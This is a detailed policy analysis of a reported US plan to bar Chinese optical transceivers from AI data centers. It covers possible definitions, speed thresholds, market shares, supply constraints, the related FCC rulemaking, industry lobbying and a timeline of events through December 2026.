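The Chinese embassy in Washington told Reuters in November that the United States was "overstretching the concept of national security" to suppress Chinese companies. *U.S. Targets Chinese Optical Transceivers at Its Own Risk* (2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Science and Technology Daily, responded more directly to the three stated harms, saying the claims came with "no evidence". It described the ban as part of a wider effort to hold back China's AI industry, alongside the limits on advanced chips, robots and inverters.

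The newspaper is right that the United States has published no evidence. But a government that wanted to use the modules against American data centers would also deny it, and neither statement includes a way for customers to check the modules. The newspaper's account of Washington's motives partly matches what the American vendors suspect, although reducing dependence on a rival is different from trying to weaken the rival.

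China also uses broad security arguments. On 5 August its commerce ministry opened a national security review of imported printing software and office equipment, The Next Web reported. The same day, the ministry barred an American company, Compliance Testing LLC, from doing business in China because of its work with the FCC. The ministry presented these steps as a response to earlier American restrictions, including the drone ban, not to the transceiver plan.

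### Narrower measures

Some critics accept the risk exists but reject a general ban. Flavio Villanustre, the chief information security officer of LexisNexis Risk Solutions, told Schuman that requiring "appropriate testing and quality controls" would be far more reasonable. Testing would work best against a flaw in every unit of a model, because a laboratory could find it by studying a few modules in depth. It would work less well if only some units had been tampered with. If 1,000 modules in a shipment of 400,000 had been tampered with, a random sample of 500 would miss all of them about 29 percent of the time. Laboratories would also have to examine each firmware update.

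FDD supports much tighter restrictions on Chinese equipment, but some of its proposals could serve as alternatives to a ban. It wants applicants for certification to give the FCC a full list of a device's hardware and software components. It would also let American companies use foreign designs if they kept exclusive control over the device's firmware and updates and provided independent security evaluations. Such control would reduce the risk from malicious transceiver updates, though not from a hidden hardware change at a factory. FDD would not ease the rules for modules made in China, because it wants officials to presume that products made there should not get exemptions.

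Requiring switches to encrypt data would address most of the risk of data theft, at modest cost where the equipment already supports encryption. Older switches might need replacing.

The government could also restrict Chinese modules only at sensitive sites, as a bill introduced in September would do for certain federal systems. Skadden notes that the July Covered List entries for inverters and robots do not restrict the federal government's own purchase or use of that equipment, so a transceiver listing on the same terms would not by itself keep Chinese modules out of a military data center. But limits on federal sites would not protect private AI companies, whose models are also valuable targets for espionage.

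None of these measures would reduce dependence on Chinese factories. An industry analyst who spoke anonymously to Fierce Network recommended doing that by combining a ban with incentives for American production, like the CHIPS Act subsidies that helped persuade the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC to expand in the United States. A Covered List entry provides no money for new factories and can guarantee them customers only by keeping competitors out.

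## Which products and companies would be caught

Which competitors a ban kept out would depend on how officials defined a new model, whether they went by the maker or the place of production, how fast a module had to be for the ban to apply, and whether they counted optics built into a switch as transceivers. Anonymous sources have given some indication of officials' thinking on all of these except built-in optics.

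### A ban on every country, with exemptions

Reuters called the measure a ban on Chinese transceivers, but three of its four sources described a broader ban. The FCC would ban imports of all new transceiver models and then exempt many non-Chinese suppliers, according to the full August story, which Aaj News ran as *Trump administration plans ban on Chinese AI data center devices* (2026). Reuters compared this approach to the earlier curbs on drones, routers, robots and inverters. The ban could therefore formally apply to factories in Japan or Thailand, even though officials were targeting China.

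How much this disrupted non-Chinese suppliers would depend on when they were exempted. Officials could write exemptions into the listing, for example for suppliers that the Pentagon had already cleared, and a company like Coherent would then face no delay. Or they could rely on Conditional Approvals. Each supplier would then have to apply, and could not import new models while it waited. The sources' description fits either approach. It also refers to "many" non-Chinese suppliers, not all, so some might remain under the ban.

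Ownership would matter again at the exemption stage, since applicants for a Conditional Approval must disclose their owners and any foreign government influence. New modules from Innolight's factory in Thailand and from an American company's factory nearby would initially face the same ban, but the American company would have a much better chance of getting an exemption. *不少对美“光模块禁令”的解读，混淆了一些概念* (2026), a commentary on the Chinese news site 观察者网, argues that this design might have the widest reach of all and would leave the decision to American security officials. That seems right, because the listing would determine only who has to ask for permission.

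Cignal AI (2026) instead read the Reuters story as suggesting a ban on particular companies. The three sources' description does not support that reading, but the effect could be similar if officials exempted nearly all suppliers that are not Chinese-owned.

### What counts as a new model

No one has reported a plan to start with models already on the market. But "new" could include much more than the next generation of modules, because the FCC requires a new authorization for any variant of an approved device, as Morrison Foerster pointed out about the earlier listings.

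Manufacturers often revise their modules, usually to make them cheaper or to use parts that are easier to get. Cignal AI thinks such revisions to 800-gigabit and 1.6-terabit modules would "certainly be considered new". The 1.6-terabit generation is still young and will go through many revisions, and the firm also expects another round of cost reductions for 800-gigabit modules.

To keep its American customers, a Chinese manufacturer would have to continue making the old design just for them, and it would probably stop at some point. Without a speed threshold, a ban on new models could therefore end most sales of Chinese modules in the United States within a few years, even if the FCC never restricted a model it had already approved.

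TrendForce, in its statement on I-Connect007, said it was still unclear how "new models" would be defined and whether there would be a transition period. A transition period would help most with modules that are finished but not yet approved. The four earlier product bans took effect without one.

### The threshold of 3.2 terabits per second

A Morgan Stanley note to clients dated 1 October 2026 made public the idea of restricting only the fastest modules. According to *光芯片股大跌，东山精密董事长袁永刚回应“研报冲击* (2026), in the Chinese business newspaper 经济观察报, the bank's strategists had met a team of lawyers in Washington who specialize in telecommunications and export controls and have direct contact with the White House and the FCC. The strategists concluded in the note that restrictions would most likely begin with 3.2-terabit modules and might come in phases, possibly starting in October. No such measure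 was introduced that month.

The note was thin evidence by itself. The Shanghai Securities News, in an article reposted by 东方财富网 as *海外政策猜想引发光通信大跌！最新解读* (2026), objected that the note took all its information from that one exchange with lawyers, relied on words such as "potential" and "could", and cited no FCC text. Reuters added some support in the November story on AsiaOne, in which two of its sources said the threshold was under consideration, though that does not mean officials have chosen it. The note had also circulated for more than a month by then, so the two accounts may not be fully independent.

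A threshold at this level would affect almost nothing that data centers buy today. Factories now ship mainly 800-gigabit modules and a growing number of 1.6-terabit ones. Morgan Stanley expects production of 3.2-terabit modules to ramp up in 2028 and widespread installation in 2029. Cignal AI also forecasts that production will begin in 2028. 第一财经's *长光华芯回应大摩报告* (2026) cites an employee of the Chinese laser-chip maker Everbright Photonics who expects volume production in 2028 to 2029.

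Yuan Yonggang is the chairman of Dongshan Precision, which owns the transceiver maker Source Photonics. He told investors on 8 October that he expects 800-gigabit modules to remain the main product through 2027, most of the market to move to 1.6 terabits around 2028, and that generation to last for quite a long time. He said the signal processor and other parts for 3.2-terabit modules did not yet exist even in rough form. Yuan had a reason to reassure investors, since his company's shares fell by the daily limit that day, but his dates agree with the other forecasts.

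Until 2028, Chinese companies could therefore keep selling American customers new 800-gigabit and 1.6-terabit models, including the revised versions that a ban without a threshold would block. Innolight could also keep working on a 2.4-terabit module for Google, a project that Cignal AI says the company has publicly confirmed. Even in 2029, many new modules would probably fall below the threshold.

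Operators could stay below the threshold for longer by using more of the slower modules. A switch that handles 102.4 terabits per second needs 32 modules at 3.2 terabits, or 64 at 1.6 terabits. The slower modules take up more space on the front of the switch and need more fibers, but engineers already build switches this way. A switch with twice the capacity would need 128 of the slower modules, which would be much harder to fit, so the threshold would matter more with each generation of switches.

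The entry would have to make clear that capacity is measured in only one direction, because a 1.6-terabit module carries that much data each way, or 3.2 terabits in total.

### An exemption for American parts

Morgan Stanley's note also mentioned an exemption that could weaken the ban considerably. According to 经济观察报's summary, a module made in China might still enter the United States if American companies supplied 65 percent of the value of its parts. A Chinese manufacturer that bought both its signal processor and its laser chips from American companies would already be close to that share.

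The figure matches the threshold in the domestic-content test for inverters and robots, but a module made in China would fail that test whatever parts it contained. The two rules would also treat chips differently. TSMC makes many signal processors in Taiwan, and one designed by Broadcom would count as American under the exemption in the note but as foreign under the existing test.

Either officials are considering a new and much looser test, or the note conflates two rules. The exemption is less certain than the speed threshold, because Reuters repeated the threshold in November but did not mention the exemption.

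On 8 October, the first day of trading after a Chinese holiday, shares in the laser-chip makers Yuanjie and Everbright fell by 20 percent, the most the exchange allows in a day. Among module makers, Innolight fell only about 3 percent and Eoptolink slightly less. The difference makes sense if investors thought module makers might be able to keep their American customers by buying more American lasers, which would take orders away from Chinese laser makers. A ban that allowed this would do more to control whose chips Chinese factories use than to reduce dependence on those factories.

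Yuan told investors that reaching 65 percent would not be especially hard. Dongshan makes its own laser chips, which by its own accounting make up only 1 to 2 percent of a module's cost, while the expensive electronic chips often come from American companies. He also said that customs officers could not check the origin of every part. As a fallback, he said, Dongshan could mount the chips on circuit boards at its American factory, which would "basically" make the module American in origin.

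That last step might satisfy a customs officer, but the domestic-content test would still count the cost of the foreign components.

### Optics built into switches and chip packages

Engineers are moving optics closer to the switch chip because sending electrical signals over a shorter distance uses less power. With co-packaged optics, the optical engine, which converts electrical signals into light, sits in the same package as the switch chip. With near-packaged optics, it sits beside that package on the circuit board. In both designs the optical engine does the same job as a transceiver, but a technician cannot pull it out of a port.

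TrendForce thinks the restrictions could extend to both designs and to the switches that contain them, though Reuters' sources mentioned only transceivers. It thinks whether those switches could still get FCC authorization matters more than whether Chinese modules could enter the country. A definition based on function, such as "devices that convert electrical signals to optical signals and back", would probably cover an optical engine, but one that described a pluggable module would not.

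Many co-packaged designs also need a separate plug-in laser to supply the light. Cignal AI expects those assembled in China to be affected. But such a laser only provides a steady beam and does not convert signals, so a ban limited to transceivers would not cover it. Officials could include it by adding "critical components" to the entry, as they did for drones.

If the ban left out built-in optics, a company could put Chinese optical engines in a new switch and sell it to data centers that could no longer buy new Chinese modules. If the ban included them, American switch makers would have to know where every optical engine came from, and might have to redesign products they were about to launch.

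Long-distance modules use a technique called coherent transmission (unrelated to the company Coherent). Cignal AI expects a ban to have little effect on them because the leading suppliers, Marvell, Acacia, Ciena and Nokia, are not Chinese and make their modules outside China. That would be true of a ban aimed at Chinese companies or factories in China. But a ban on all foreign-produced transceivers would cover any of these modules made outside the United States, at least until their makers got exemptions.

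### Chinese companies or Chinese factories

Innolight and other Chinese transceiver makers have rapidly added production capacity in Thailand and Indonesia, according to Cignal AI. Counterpoint Research's *Innolight, Coherent, Lumentum* (2026) says that final assembly and testing for American customers often take place in Southeast Asia.

American companies also manufacture abroad. Coherent does some of its manufacturing in China. Lumentum makes its modules outside China, according to Cignal AI, and only recently re-entered the module business by buying Cloud Light. Coherent and Lumentum are both shifting more production to partners in Southeast Asia, according to a TrendForce analysis in I-Connect007's *AI Interconnect Boom Drives Southeast Asia Outsourcing Expansion*. Texas-based Applied Optoelectronics has also had factories in Taiwan and China.

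The table shows how a new module from each company would be treated under three possible definitions, assuming that the module is fast enough for the ban to apply and that a company-based entry would name Innolight, Eoptolink and their affiliates.

| Module | Company-based entry | "Produced in China" | "Produced in a foreign country" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Innolight or Eoptolink, made in China | Banned | Banned | Banned |
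| Innolight or Eoptolink, made in Southeast Asia | Banned | Probably allowed, unless design or control in China counts as production | Banned unless exempted |
| Coherent, made in China | Allowed | Banned | Banned unless exempted |
| Coherent, Lumentum or Applied Optoelectronics, made elsewhere abroad | Allowed | Allowed | Banned unless exempted |
| Coherent, Lumentum or Applied Optoelectronics, made in the United States | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed if it passes the domestic-content test |

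A ban on modules produced in China could keep out a module that the American company Coherent makes in a Chinese factory while letting in one that the Chinese company Innolight makes in Thailand. Cignal AI considers any rule based on country of origin "straightforward to route around", and Chinese manufacturers already have the factories abroad to do it.

Officials could make this harder by considering more than the last stage of production, as they did for routers. According to the commentary in 观察者网, the FCC may also consider who controls a product's firmware, so moving only the final assembly to Thailand might not be enough to avoid the ban.

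A company-based entry would deal with overseas factories directly. According to the same commentary, FCC guidance treats a company as a producer if it has substantial responsibility for or control over a major stage such as design, manufacturing or assembly, and one product can have several producers. That would help answer some questions Cignal AI asked after the Reuters story. One was whether a TeraHop module assembled in Malaysia with American chips would count as Chinese. TeraHop is the brand Innolight uses outside China, and the answer would be yes if TeraHop were an affiliate of a listed Innolight. A module that Innolight made and Cisco sold under its own name would probably also be banned, because Innolight would still be one of its producers.

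This approach also has gaps. It would not cover Chinese suppliers that the determination did not name. If they were not named, smaller suppliers such as HG Genuine and Source Photonics could take over some of Innolight's and Eoptolink's American orders. Counterpoint Research expects that a ban based on corporate ownership would lead Chinese manufacturers to restructure or form joint ventures.

The foreign-produced definition closes most of these gaps by covering every factory abroad, but it also brings American companies under the ban, as Arnold & Porter warned. The exemptions for non-Chinese suppliers that Reuters' sources described are therefore an important part of the design.

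### How much of the market Chinese companies have

Press figures for China's share of the transceiver market are hard to compare because they measure revenue, units or factory capacity, in different periods. Innolight's share is also higher for faster modules, according to figures from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua in The Star's *Economic Watch* (2026).

| Share | What it measures | Source |
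|---|---|---|
| 27% | Innolight's share of worldwide revenue from data center transceivers, 2025 | Counterpoint Research |
| 34% | Innolight's share of worldwide revenue from optical components for data communications, first quarter of 2026 | Cignal AI |
| Over 40% | Innolight's share of the market for 800-gigabit modules, 2025 | The Star |
| 50% to 70% | Innolight's estimated share of the market for 1.6-terabit modules, 2025 | The Star |
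| Nearly two-thirds | Chinese makers' share of units supplied worldwide | Counterpoint Research |
| About 60% | Chinese makers' share of worldwide revenue from these modules | Counterpoint Research |
| About 56% | Chinese makers' share of worldwide contract manufacturing capacity, 2026 | I-Connect007 |

The two estimates of Innolight's share, 27 percent quoted by Reuters and 34 percent from Cignal AI, may differ mostly because they are for different dates. Cignal AI presented its figure as a correction, but it also puts Innolight's share at 25 percent in the first quarter of 2025, so an average of about 27 percent for that year is plausible.

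If Chinese companies sell two-thirds of the modules but earn only 60 percent of the revenue, their average module costs about three-quarters as much as the average module from other suppliers. This may be partly because Chinese companies sell more of the slower types.

TrendForce estimates that Chinese companies have 56 percent of manufacturing capacity for the modules, wherever they sell them. Martindale's headline in Tom's Hardware called this capacity figure "global market share". The 46 percent figure in the same TrendForce statement is more relevant because it covers only Innolight, Eoptolink and Cambridge Industries Group, the suppliers it describes as serving North America.

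The effect of a ban would depend on what share of American purchases comes from Chinese companies, which none of these figures shows. The best clue is Cignal AI's estimate that large American cloud companies account for more than 60 percent of Innolight's business. Innolight earned $2.6 billion from these components in the first quarter of 2026, so those customers probably spent more than $1.5 billion with it that quarter.

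### American chips in Chinese modules

Chinese companies assemble and test the transceivers, but they in turn depend on foreign suppliers, many of them American, for the signal processors and most of the high-end lasers, which are the hardest components to copy.

The laser market is concentrated. LEDinside (2026) reports a TrendForce estimate that Broadcom, Japan's Sumitomo Electric, Coherent and the Taiwanese suppliers LandMark and LuxNet together have about 74 percent of the capacity for continuous-wave lasers, an important type. Caixin Global (2026) names Yuanjie as one of the Chinese suppliers catching up in optical chips, helped by investment from Innolight.

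A ban on Chinese modules could therefore hurt American chip companies, which would lose orders from their largest customers until other module makers had expanded. Yuan said that the whole industry was waiting for TSMC to make more signal processors and AI chips, so other module makers might reduce this loss by quickly buying any processors that Innolight could no longer use.

Beijing could also respond by restricting materials that every module maker needs. Cignal AI calls the situation "mutually assured destruction" and points to packaging, substrates and optical isolators (small parts that stop light from reflecting back into the laser). TrendForce warns about indium phosphide, the material used in many of the lasers. A Texas factory with American lasers and processors could still stop production for lack of an isolator.

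### How quickly other suppliers could take over

Making enough modules is the main obstacle. Most high-end lasers already come from outside China, according to Cignal AI, and suppliers are adding capacity. Assembly takes longer to expand because workers and machines have to align tiny optical parts very precisely, and customers test a supplier's modules at length before placing large orders.

Counterpoint Research does not expect Coherent and Lumentum to be able to replace Innolight and Eoptolink within 12 to 24 months. Cignal AI thinks it would take years for Fabrinet, a contract manufacturer that already makes modules for Nvidia and others, to replace the main Chinese suppliers. Analysts cited by Caixin Global warned that non-Chinese companies could meet only 20 to 30 percent of demand if the United States cut off Chinese supply. Those companies already sell a third of all modules, so the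 estimate probably refers only to the fastest types or only to American demand.

According to Morgan Stanley's note, Applied Optoelectronics is the only American transceiver maker with real scale, and it expects to be able to make about 650,000 modules a month at 800 gigabits and 1.6 terabits by the end of 2026. One month's output would be enough for a network of about 160,000 AI chips at four modules per chip. But the Chinese companies Innolight and Eoptolink can together make over 5 million modules a month, more than eight times as many. Applied Optoelectronics was also starting from a low base, with $81 million in revenue from data communications components in the first quarter of 2026, about one thirty-second of Innolight's.

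Demand is also growing. TrendForce's *AI Optical Interconnect Boom Drives U.S. Firms to Expand Southeast Asia Outsourcing* (2026) projects that worldwide shipments will exceed 92 million modules in 2026, up from 26.5 million in 2023. New factories would have to keep up with this growth before they could replace any Chinese production.

Non-Chinese suppliers are also building much of their new capacity in Southeast Asia, and a ban on foreign-produced modules would cover the modules made there. If exemptions came late, the ban could hold back the suppliers that the United States needs to replace Innolight.

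The 3.2-terabit threshold would ease this problem. A 24-month period starting in November 2026 would end in late 2028, around when those modules should reach volume production. But other suppliers would need both a competitive 3.2-terabit product and enough factory space, and Cignal AI expects Innolight to be one of the leaders in that generation.

They would also need a reason to invest. Lumentum, Broadcom and Coherent earn their highest margins on components and have little interest in assembling more modules, according to Cignal AI. Contract manufacturers such as Fabrinet, Sanmina and Jabil could benefit from a ban, but only if they spent heavily on new capacity and trusted Washington not to reverse the policy six months later. On the Chinese side, Yuan similarly told investors that a definite rule would be good for module makers because they could finally plan around it.

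## Public comment, lobbying and the timetable

The public has had no formal chance to comment on the transceiver ban, and probably will not get one before it takes effect. The FCC has published no text of the ban, and no one has reported a docket (the FCC's public file for a proceeding) on transceivers. The FCC added the four earlier product categories to the Covered List without a comment period. The Disruptive Competition Project's *A Tailored Approach to Meet National Security Objectives* (2026), a blog post from a technology trade group, warns that businesses may have no opportunity to respond before a listing restricts their products.

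Anyone can still write to the FCC. A company could, for example, send a letter to WC Docket No. 18-89, an older docket on supply-chain security where the FCC files its notices of new listings. But the FCC does not have to answer the letter, and could not weigh commercial harm against a security finding.

### How an ordinary rulemaking compares

In an ordinary rulemaking, anyone can comment on the rule the FCC proposes in the Federal Register, the government's daily journal, and then reply to other comments in a second round. Companies can also meet FCC officials, but they generally have to file a summary of the meeting in the docket. The commissioners then vote on a final order, which must address significant objections, and the rules normally take effect at least 30 days after publication.

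Rulemaking takes months even when the FCC hurries. Its July 2026 document on equipment authorization, FCC 26-50, contained both final rules and new proposals. The reply period for the proposals ended 67 days after the document's release, and the final rules took effect 83 days after the commissioners adopted them. At that pace, a transceiver rule would need about five months, even if the commissioners voted as soon as the reply period ended. The final rules in FCC 26-50 took much longer to develop. In its press release, the FCC (2026) traced the ban on components from listed companies to a 2021 proposal.

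Outside comments can change what the FCC decides. In October 2025 Eagle Electronics, an American maker of electronic modules, wrote to the FCC about the phrase "produced by". It feared that a device would count as foreign because its original design came from abroad, even if an American company had since redeveloped and secured it. The FCC added a footnote saying it had not meant to treat the origin of a design as the only factor. In July 2026 it asked the public whether to write Eagle's suggested exception into its rules. A transceiver company with the same worry would have no comparable opportunity to raise it before a listing.

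Officials have a practical reason to act without warning, because a long comment period would give Chinese manufacturers time to complete SDoCs for finished models before the ban. But Reuters' August story already warned them, and the reason gets weaker the longer the plan takes. The president of the Technology Policy Institute also sees a drawback to skipping these steps, arguing that deliberation is what makes the FCC's expertise useful.

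### The rulemaking people confuse with the ban

The proposals in FCC 26-50 make up the further notice of proposed rulemaking (FNPRM) in ET Docket No. 21-232. All three commissioners approved the document on 22 July, and the agency released it the next day. The FCC published the proposals in the Federal Register on 7 August, with comments due by 8 September and replies by 21 September (FCC, 2026).

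On 14 August, ten trade groups asked the FCC to extend the comment deadline by about a month and the reply deadline by six weeks. They argued that the questions were complex and that the proposals would affect much of the American economy. On 26 August, the FCC extended the reply deadline by one week, to 28 September, and refused the rest of the request, saying that national security required "expeditious action".

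The FNPRM's proposals would not by themselves ban Chinese optical transceivers, though several would make a later listing stricter or easier to enforce. The FCC mentioned transceivers when it asked which components companies should have to disclose. People understandably confuse the FNPRM with the ban because it mentions transceivers and appeared in the Federal Register three days after the Reuters story.

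### What the proposals would mean for transceivers

The FCC wants to require certification for every new device in a "Covered List sector", a product category listed by place of production, such as routers. If the FCC listed transceivers this way and applied the rule to them, even a manufacturer in Texas would need approval from a certification body and could no longer declare its own modules compliant. The FCC asked whether the rule should cover future sectors, and whether it should exempt trusted suppliers or apply only to products from foreign adversary countries. It also asked whether the rule would affect closer to 10,000 or 100,000 products each year.

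Applicants for certification would have to list all the hardware and software in the device, name each component's producer and place of production, and state what percentage of the components' value came from each country. The percentages would help the FCC check whether a module passed the domestic-content test. Applicants would have to report any change within 30 days. The agency estimated that the lists would cost up to $10,000 per hardware product and under $5,000 per existing software program, and that about half of the equipment seeking authorization already met the requirement.

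Instead of requiring a complete list, the FCC could require information only about certain critical components, and it gave semiconductors, radio modules and optical transceivers as examples. A company seeking certification for a switch would then have to disclose who made the transceivers inside it, and where. But most wired network switches don't need certification, so this would reveal little unless the FCC extended the requirement to equipment with an SDoC.

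It might do so through another proposal, which would require suppliers to register every SDoC device and would give each one a public number. The FCC decided against collecting this information in 1996, partly because one of its databases could not store it. With registration, a customs officer could look up a transceiver module, and the FCC would have a record of which models suppliers had declared before a listing. The FCC also asked whether registrations should include the component lists.

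The FCC has also proposed refusing authorization to any new device that contains any component from a listed company. This would matter most if a determination named a company such as Innolight. It would then block another company's new switch containing Innolight modules, which the current component rule probably would not. A milder alternative would let the applicant try to prove that the device posed no unacceptable risk. The FCC tentatively estimated the cost at under $50 million a year, but it made that estimate when no major Chinese transceiver maker was on the list.

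The agency also proposed a standard definition of "produced in a foreign country" that would cover any product failing the 65 percent domestic-content test already used for inverters and robots. It asked about a stricter test, based on the rules for "Made in USA" labels, that would require all or virtually all of the components to be American. The hypothetical Texas module with 67.5 percent domestic parts would pass the first test but fail the second. The FCC also asked whether employing a single designer abroad should make a product foreign.

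Authorizations currently do not expire. The FCC asked whether they should, perhaps after ten years, and said that listed equipment could not get a new authorization. This would eventually end sales of older models, which can normally stay on sale after a listing. But a ten-year limit would have little effect on transceivers, because a module authorized in 2027 would stay authorized until 2037, when most data centers will probably have moved to faster modules. A limit of three or four years would have a much larger effect.

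One proposal would relax the rules by making permanent the FCC's temporary waivers for software and firmware updates, so that companies could keep fixing authorized products after a listing. The draft wording seems to contain a mistake. In its explanation, the FCC said it wanted to allow updates for all previously authorized equipment on the list, but one of the proposed rules, as the FCC corrected it on 13 August, allows them only for equipment listed by producer. That would exclude drones and routers listed by place of production, for which the FCC created the waivers. If the FCC adopted this wording, makers of transceivers listed by place of production might still need a separate waiver.

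The FNPRM shows that a listing could affect undersea cables as well as data centers. Under rules adopted in 2025, companies with new licenses to land undersea cables in the United States may not use Covered List equipment in their cable systems. These systems use optical transceivers at the shore end, so a broad listing could restrict which modules cable operators may use, as well as which they may import. The FCC has proposed to apply the restriction only to equipment listed by producer, unless a determination specifically mentions a threat to undersea cables.

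### What the filings argued

INCOMPAS (2026), a trade group whose members build communications networks and data centers, argued that the FCC was going beyond its role. It said Congress had assigned particular national security sources to identify risks and told the FCC to implement their findings, not expand them. In its view, the agency's power over radio interference does not extend to the origin of every part in a device. It also warned that companies could be held liable for information they cannot verify about distant suppliers.

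If the FCC accepted these arguments, it would have less room to add its own restrictions to a transceiver listing, such as a ban on switches containing listed modules. The arguments would not affect the listing itself, and INCOMPAS's account of the law supports the FCC's position that it must follow a valid determination.

The Computer & Communications Industry Association, in a statement by CCIA (2026), asked the FCC to concentrate on foreign adversaries. It supported its case with a study of what the 2026 restrictions would cost over five years:

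| What the estimate includes | Cost over five years |
|---|---|
| Listings by place of production | $4.4 billion |
| All the FCC's 2026 Covered List actions | $5.3 billion |
| All of these actions plus the proposed rules | $7.7 billion |

The FCC had published an estimate of only $489 million. Most of the difference comes from what each side counted. In its announcement of the study, CCIA (2026) acknowledged that the FCC's figure covers only the rules adopted on 22 July, so it leaves out the product listings. Subtracting those listings from CCIA's $5.3 billion leaves about $900 million. If that is the amount for the July rules, CCIA's estimate for them is nearly twice the FCC's, while its full estimate is nearly eleven times the FCC's.

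According to the abstract of CCIA's *The Supply Chain Costs of the FCC’s 2026 Covered List Regime*, restricting only production in adversary countries would save $4.3 billion, nearly the whole cost of the listings that are based on place of production. This implies that American buyers could replace Chinese routers, drones, inverters and robots fairly cheaply, as long as friendly countries could supply them. Transceivers would be harder to replace, because Chinese companies make most of the fastest ones and their competitors cannot expand quickly. CCIA's totals do not include a transceiver ban, and the full study is password-protected, so the public cannot check its assumptions.

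In its comment of 7 August, the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD) asked the FCC to go further and refuse authorization to devices containing any component from a listed company or sector. If foreign-produced transceivers became a listed sector, the restriction would also block new switches containing them. FDD recognized that the restriction would be expensive and suggested phasing it in through longer deadlines or by starting with critical infrastructure.

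FDD also supported expiry dates for all authorizations. It disagreed with the FCC about updates, and wants the agency to screen security patches for listed equipment before companies release them, but to let routine maintenance updates through. Screening might catch a malicious update to a Chinese transceiver, but it could also delay an urgent repair.

FDD and CCIA both want the government to treat products from adversary countries more strictly than products from allies. CCIA would leave allied products largely unrestricted, whereas FDD would still count them as foreign but make exemptions easier to get than for Chinese products.

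### How the industry was heard on transceivers

On 13 August, nine days after Reuters reported the planned ban, the Information Technology Industry Council (ITI) sent the FCC a letter asking it to "refrain from adding optical transceivers" to the list, according to the Reuters story of 11 November on AsiaOne. ITI warned that supply disruptions could affect data center construction and American leadership in AI.

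The industry had a better chance of influencing a determination by lobbying the White House. Some weeks after the August story, Microsoft and a few other companies met officials from the National Security Council and the Office of Science and Technology Policy, which advises the president on technology. Two of Reuters' sources said the companies described the supply problems a ban would cause.

The FCC's rules on disclosing meetings do not apply to the White House, and the public learned of these meetings only from anonymous sources, more than two months after the ban was first reported. Microsoft declined to comment. It has a lot at stake, with 35 data centers under construction in the United States and another 134 planned, according to figures from the research company Cleanview that Reuters cited. On 18 November, Reuters named Amazon, Google and Meta in a headline about lobbying against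 the ban.

The companies' main argument is that a ban could slow data center construction enough to damage America's lead over China in AI. ITI's general counsel, John Miller, warned of AI chips sitting idle and told Reuters that a ban could nearly halt construction.

The warning about idle chips is a strong argument against a ban on all Chinese modules, but a much weaker one against the ban Reuters described. Chips that companies have already bought can generally use transceivers already on the market, and a ban on new models would normally let those imports continue. The chips could still sit idle if the FCC later blocked authorized models, or if manufacturers stopped making the approved versions and could not import revised ones. A ban limited to 3.2-terabit modules would hardly affect chips already bought. The industry's concern about later generations of chips is better founded, since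 those may need modules that are not yet authorized.

Reuters wrote that a 3.2-terabit threshold could avoid antagonizing either American companies or Beijing while giving American manufacturers time to expand. If officials adopted it, the companies would win a large concession, though they would not have stopped the ban. There is no public evidence that the companies' lobbying produced the idea.

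### Why headlines said transceivers had escaped

In mid-September several publications reported that Chinese transceivers had avoided the FCC's restrictions. Kwon relayed a *South China Morning Post* story to this effect to Korean readers on 14 September, and Lee and Cheng reported the same in the trade publication DIGITIMES the next day. These reports were about the final component rule in FCC 26-50, not the ban that Reuters had reported. The commissioners had adopted the rule in July, two weeks before the Reuters story. The only new step in September was the rule's publication in the Federal Register, which the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻 said in *FCC靴子落地，国产光模块可以松一口气了？* would happen on the 11th.

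The component rule could not have added Innolight, Eoptolink or other Chinese suppliers to the FCC's list, because the FCC needs a determination to name a company. The article reported their absence as good news, but it is no evidence about the separate plan. The article also wrongly claimed that the FCC had added transceivers to the Covered List on 22 July. Arnold & Porter wrote on 2 September that the FCC had announced no such addition.

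Five weeks before DIGITIMES reported that transceivers had avoided the curbs, its article *FCC 26-50 extends US tech controls to chips, optical transceivers* (Li, 2026) said the same document created new compliance risks for them. Each headline was partly right. Transceivers as a category are not on the list, but a new transceiver with a working chip from a company such as Huawei may be unable to get an authorization. In October, *FCC新规落地 光模块整机豁免 国产芯片加速突围* (2026), published by another Chinese financial site, 中财网, called complete modules "exempt" but noted that the chips inside them could fall under the rule. "Exempt" suggests that the FCC decided to spare the modules, when it had simply not listed them.

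Sources also give different dates for when the component rule took effect. Lerman Senter's *FCC Changes Equipment Authorization Rules* gives 8 September, probably because the law firm counted 30 days from the publication of the proposals on 7 August. According to the FCC's correction of 13 August, the 30 days run from the publication of the final rules. Thirty days after 11 September is a Sunday, and the next day is a federal holiday, which explains why other sources give 13 October.

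### The bill in Congress and the talks with China

In September a bipartisan group of lawmakers introduced a bill to stop the federal government from equipping sensitive systems with Chinese-made transceivers. Private companies could still import the modules for their own data centers. Unlike a typical Covered List entry, such a law could also cover models already on the market.

The bill has little time to pass, because it lapses when a new Congress begins in January 2027, and its sponsors would then have to reintroduce it. They could also try to attach it to a larger bill, as Congress did with its requirements for DJI and Autel in the defense authorization act for 2025. Reuters presented the bill as a sign that lawmakers might not wait for the administration. The bill does show bipartisan support for restricting these modules, but only in government systems.

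Relations with Beijing could delay or shape the ban. The administration shelved a broader restriction on Chinese data center equipment after the trade truce of October 2025. Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November 2026, while the transceiver plan was still under discussion. Voice of America and others reported results on human control of AI, but not on imports of network equipment. Officials could still hold back the ban to protect the truce or use it as leverage in negotiations, but no one has publicly said they are doing either.

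### From August to December 2026

Much of what happened in these months concerned FCC 26-50 or other measures, not the ban itself.

| Date | Event | Connection to the ban |
|---|---|---|
| 4 August | Reuters reports that the FCC is drafting a ban | Direct, from anonymous sources |
| 7 August | The FCC publishes the FNPRM in the Federal Register | Separate rulemaking |
| 13 August | ITI writes to the FCC | Direct |
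| Weeks after 4 August | Microsoft and others meet White House officials | Direct, from anonymous sources |
| 8 September | Comments on the FNPRM are due | Separate rulemaking |
| Mid-September | Headlines report that transceivers have avoided the curbs | Mistaken link to the component rule |
| September | Lawmakers introduce a bill on federal systems | Related, but would not ban imports |
| 28 September | Replies on the FNPRM are due | Separate rulemaking |
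| 1 October | Morgan Stanley tells clients that restrictions may start at 3.2 terabits | Direct, secondhand |
| 13 October | The component rule takes effect | Separate rule |
| 11 November | Reuters reports the lobbying and says the threshold is under consideration | Direct, from anonymous sources |
| 18 November | Reuters reports that the plan is moving forward but could still be dropped | Direct, from anonymous sources |
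| November | Trump and Xi meet in Shenzhen | Background |
| 6 December | No listing or determination has been reported | Current position |

On 6 December officials could still meet their reported aim of publishing the ban in 2026, because the last steps can happen very quickly.

### The steps that remain

Officials must first decide what the ban covers, including the speed threshold, the countries or companies, and any exemptions. An interagency body or a single agency such as DoW must then issue a national security determination.

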